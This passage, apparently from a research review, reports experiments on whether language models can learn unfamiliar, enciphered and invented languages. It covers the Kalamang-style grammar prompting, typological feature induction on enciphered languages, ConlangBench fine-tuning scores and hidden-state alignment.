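| Plural nouns | 15 | 66 | 68 | 100 |
| Plural masculine nouns with adjectives | 2.5 | 31 | 59 | 96 |
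| Verb forms | 6 | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| Verbs with plural nouns | 0 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Average of all 14 kinds | 1.8 | 9.5 | 22.8 | 32.4 |

With the dictionary alone, the averages were 0% into the new language and 2.4% into English. The grammar passages helped more than the examples, which is the opposite of what Aycock and colleagues found for Kalamang. But the tasks were very different. GPT-4o-mini had to translate a short phrase and was given exactly the rule it needed, whereas a model given a whole grammar book has to find the relevant rules and combine them. Even with the right rule supplied, the advantage of the grammar passages shrank quickly as the phrases became more complex.

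Fine-tuning raised the average for translation into the new languages from 9.5% to 62.9%. Because the cipher key changed with every training example, the model couldn't have done this by memorising words. But all the training examples came from French or reversed French, and the improvement didn't extend to enciphered Latin. In translation from Latin into English, average accuracy across prompts fell from 10.25% to 1.33%. The model seems to have become better at applying French rules to enciphered text, but not at learning an unfamiliar grammar.

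### Learning a new grammar or copying a known one?

A translation can fail because the model didn't work out a rule or because it couldn't apply the rule. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, tested only whether models could work out rules. They showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, then asked a question about its grammar, such as whether numbers come before or after nouns. The correct answers came from Grambank, a database compiled by linguists.

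Without a cipher, the models often recognised the language. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly named 66% of the 195 languages in the study from 16 pairs of sentences. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences barely changed its answers. Gemma still quoted sentences as evidence in 80% of its replies and pointed out the mismatch in only 3.5%. It apparently answered from memory and used the sentences mainly to identify the language.

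Zhang and colleagues then enciphered the 127 languages that use Latin script and suited their method. They replaced accents as well as letters, drawing on characters from many languages. Shuffling letters within a language's own alphabet would have been too weak, because 87% of the Latin-script languages can be identified by their unique sets of special characters. GPT-5.1 may have recognised enciphered Polish in this way, since the text still contained letters such as "ł" and "ę".

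| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages named from 16 pairs, original text | 64% | 58% | 80% |
| Languages named from 16 pairs, enciphered text | 0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Once Gemma and Qwen could no longer recognise the languages, they did use the translations. Going from 16 to 128 pairs raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for Gemma and 2.3 for Qwen. With 128 pairs, shuffling the translations lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma and 6.1 for Qwen.

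Much of this gain came from assuming that the new language worked like English. In Hausa, "three months" is "watanni uku", literally "months three". Given the enciphered version, Qwen matched the words with the English ones but answered that the number comes first, as in English. English grammar gives the right answer to 62% of the questions, close to Gemma's 64% accuracy with 128 enciphered pairs.

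To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages. Japanese, for example, puts the verb at the end of the sentence. When the translations were in Japanese, Gemma wrongly described 74% of the languages that don't do this as putting the verb last, compared with 15% when it saw no translations. Overall, adding translations made Gemma 20 percentage points more likely to give the answer that was true of the translation language, but no more likely to give the answer that was true of the new language. Letting the models reason for longer didn't improve their accuracy.

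Instead of learning a language or breaking a code, a model may treat an unfamiliar text as a familiar language with different words. This would also explain why GPT-5.1 could make some sense of enciphered text with a dictionary but wrote it so badly.

The cipher itself accounts for part of the difficulty. There were 15 languages, out of 127, that no model could identify even in their original spelling, so the cipher had little knowledge to block. Enciphering them still lowered Gemma's accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 15.2 for the other 112 languages. Enciphered text had about 1.3 times as many tokens, which may have made it harder to process. The cipher may also have hidden clues to a language's family in the original spelling.

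### Training on invented languages

A prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, tested what models can learn from many more. They collected translated sentences in 21 invented languages and fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B separately on the eight with the most data. These are the scores before and after about a million tokens of training, using chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words:

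| Language | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Ido | 37.5 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
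| Lingua Franca Nova | 30.3 | 64.2 | 53.4 | 67.2 |

The last four languages take their words from European languages in easily recognisable forms, and the model could translate them fairly well from the start. Quenya (from *The Lord of the Rings*) and Klingon (from *Star Trek*) have largely original vocabularies, and their scores stayed low for about the first 16,000 tokens, then rose steeply. Lojban, designed around formal logic, also draws on natural languages but changes their words so much that they are hard to recognise.

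Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers describe most things by combining words. Before training, the model left "eels" untranslated in "My hovercraft is full of eels". After training on about 262,000 tokens, it wrote "kala linja" (rope fish) for "eels" and "tomo tawa telo" (water-moving house) for "hovercraft". It had learned how the language builds descriptions as well as what individual words mean. The small vocabulary also makes translation into English ambiguous, which probably explains why Toki Pona had the lowest score in that direction after training.

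These eight languages are rare in training data but not unseen, since all have communities and texts online. Jeong and colleagues found that invented languages with borrowed vocabulary scored higher the more often they appeared in OLMo 2's training text, but found no such relationship for those with original vocabulary. The test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, so the model might do worse on other kinds of text.

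### What happens to the hidden states?

Nearly all of these results are behavioural, so they show what a model can learn to do with a new language, but not where it represents the language or whether it uses the same components as for English. A model that translates a Klingon word correctly might have linked the word to an existing concept or learned a separate rule for turning one string into another.

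Jeong and colleagues did take one internal measurement. For each of the eight languages, they chose 100 words with their English meanings and compared the hidden states at every layer, calculating:

alignment = (average similarity of correct pairs) − (average similarity of incorrect pairs)

If a word has an average similarity of 0.70 to its own meaning and 0.65 to the meanings of other words, its alignment is 0.05. As with MEXA, comparing against incorrect pairs prevents a high score when hidden states are similar regardless of meaning.

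Averaged across layers and languages, alignment rose as training continued. The invented words were therefore moving closer to their own English meanings in particular, as expected if the model was attaching them to concepts it already had. However, the researchers didn't change any hidden states to see whether the translations depended on this alignment, which could be done with activation patching.

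The measurement also doesn't apply to learning from a prompt, because fine-tuning changes the weights. *ICL CIPHERS* comes closer, with evidence that models decode substituted words internally. But it replaced only some of the words in its English sentences, so the models still had familiar text around them, which they would not have in Kalamang or an enciphered language.
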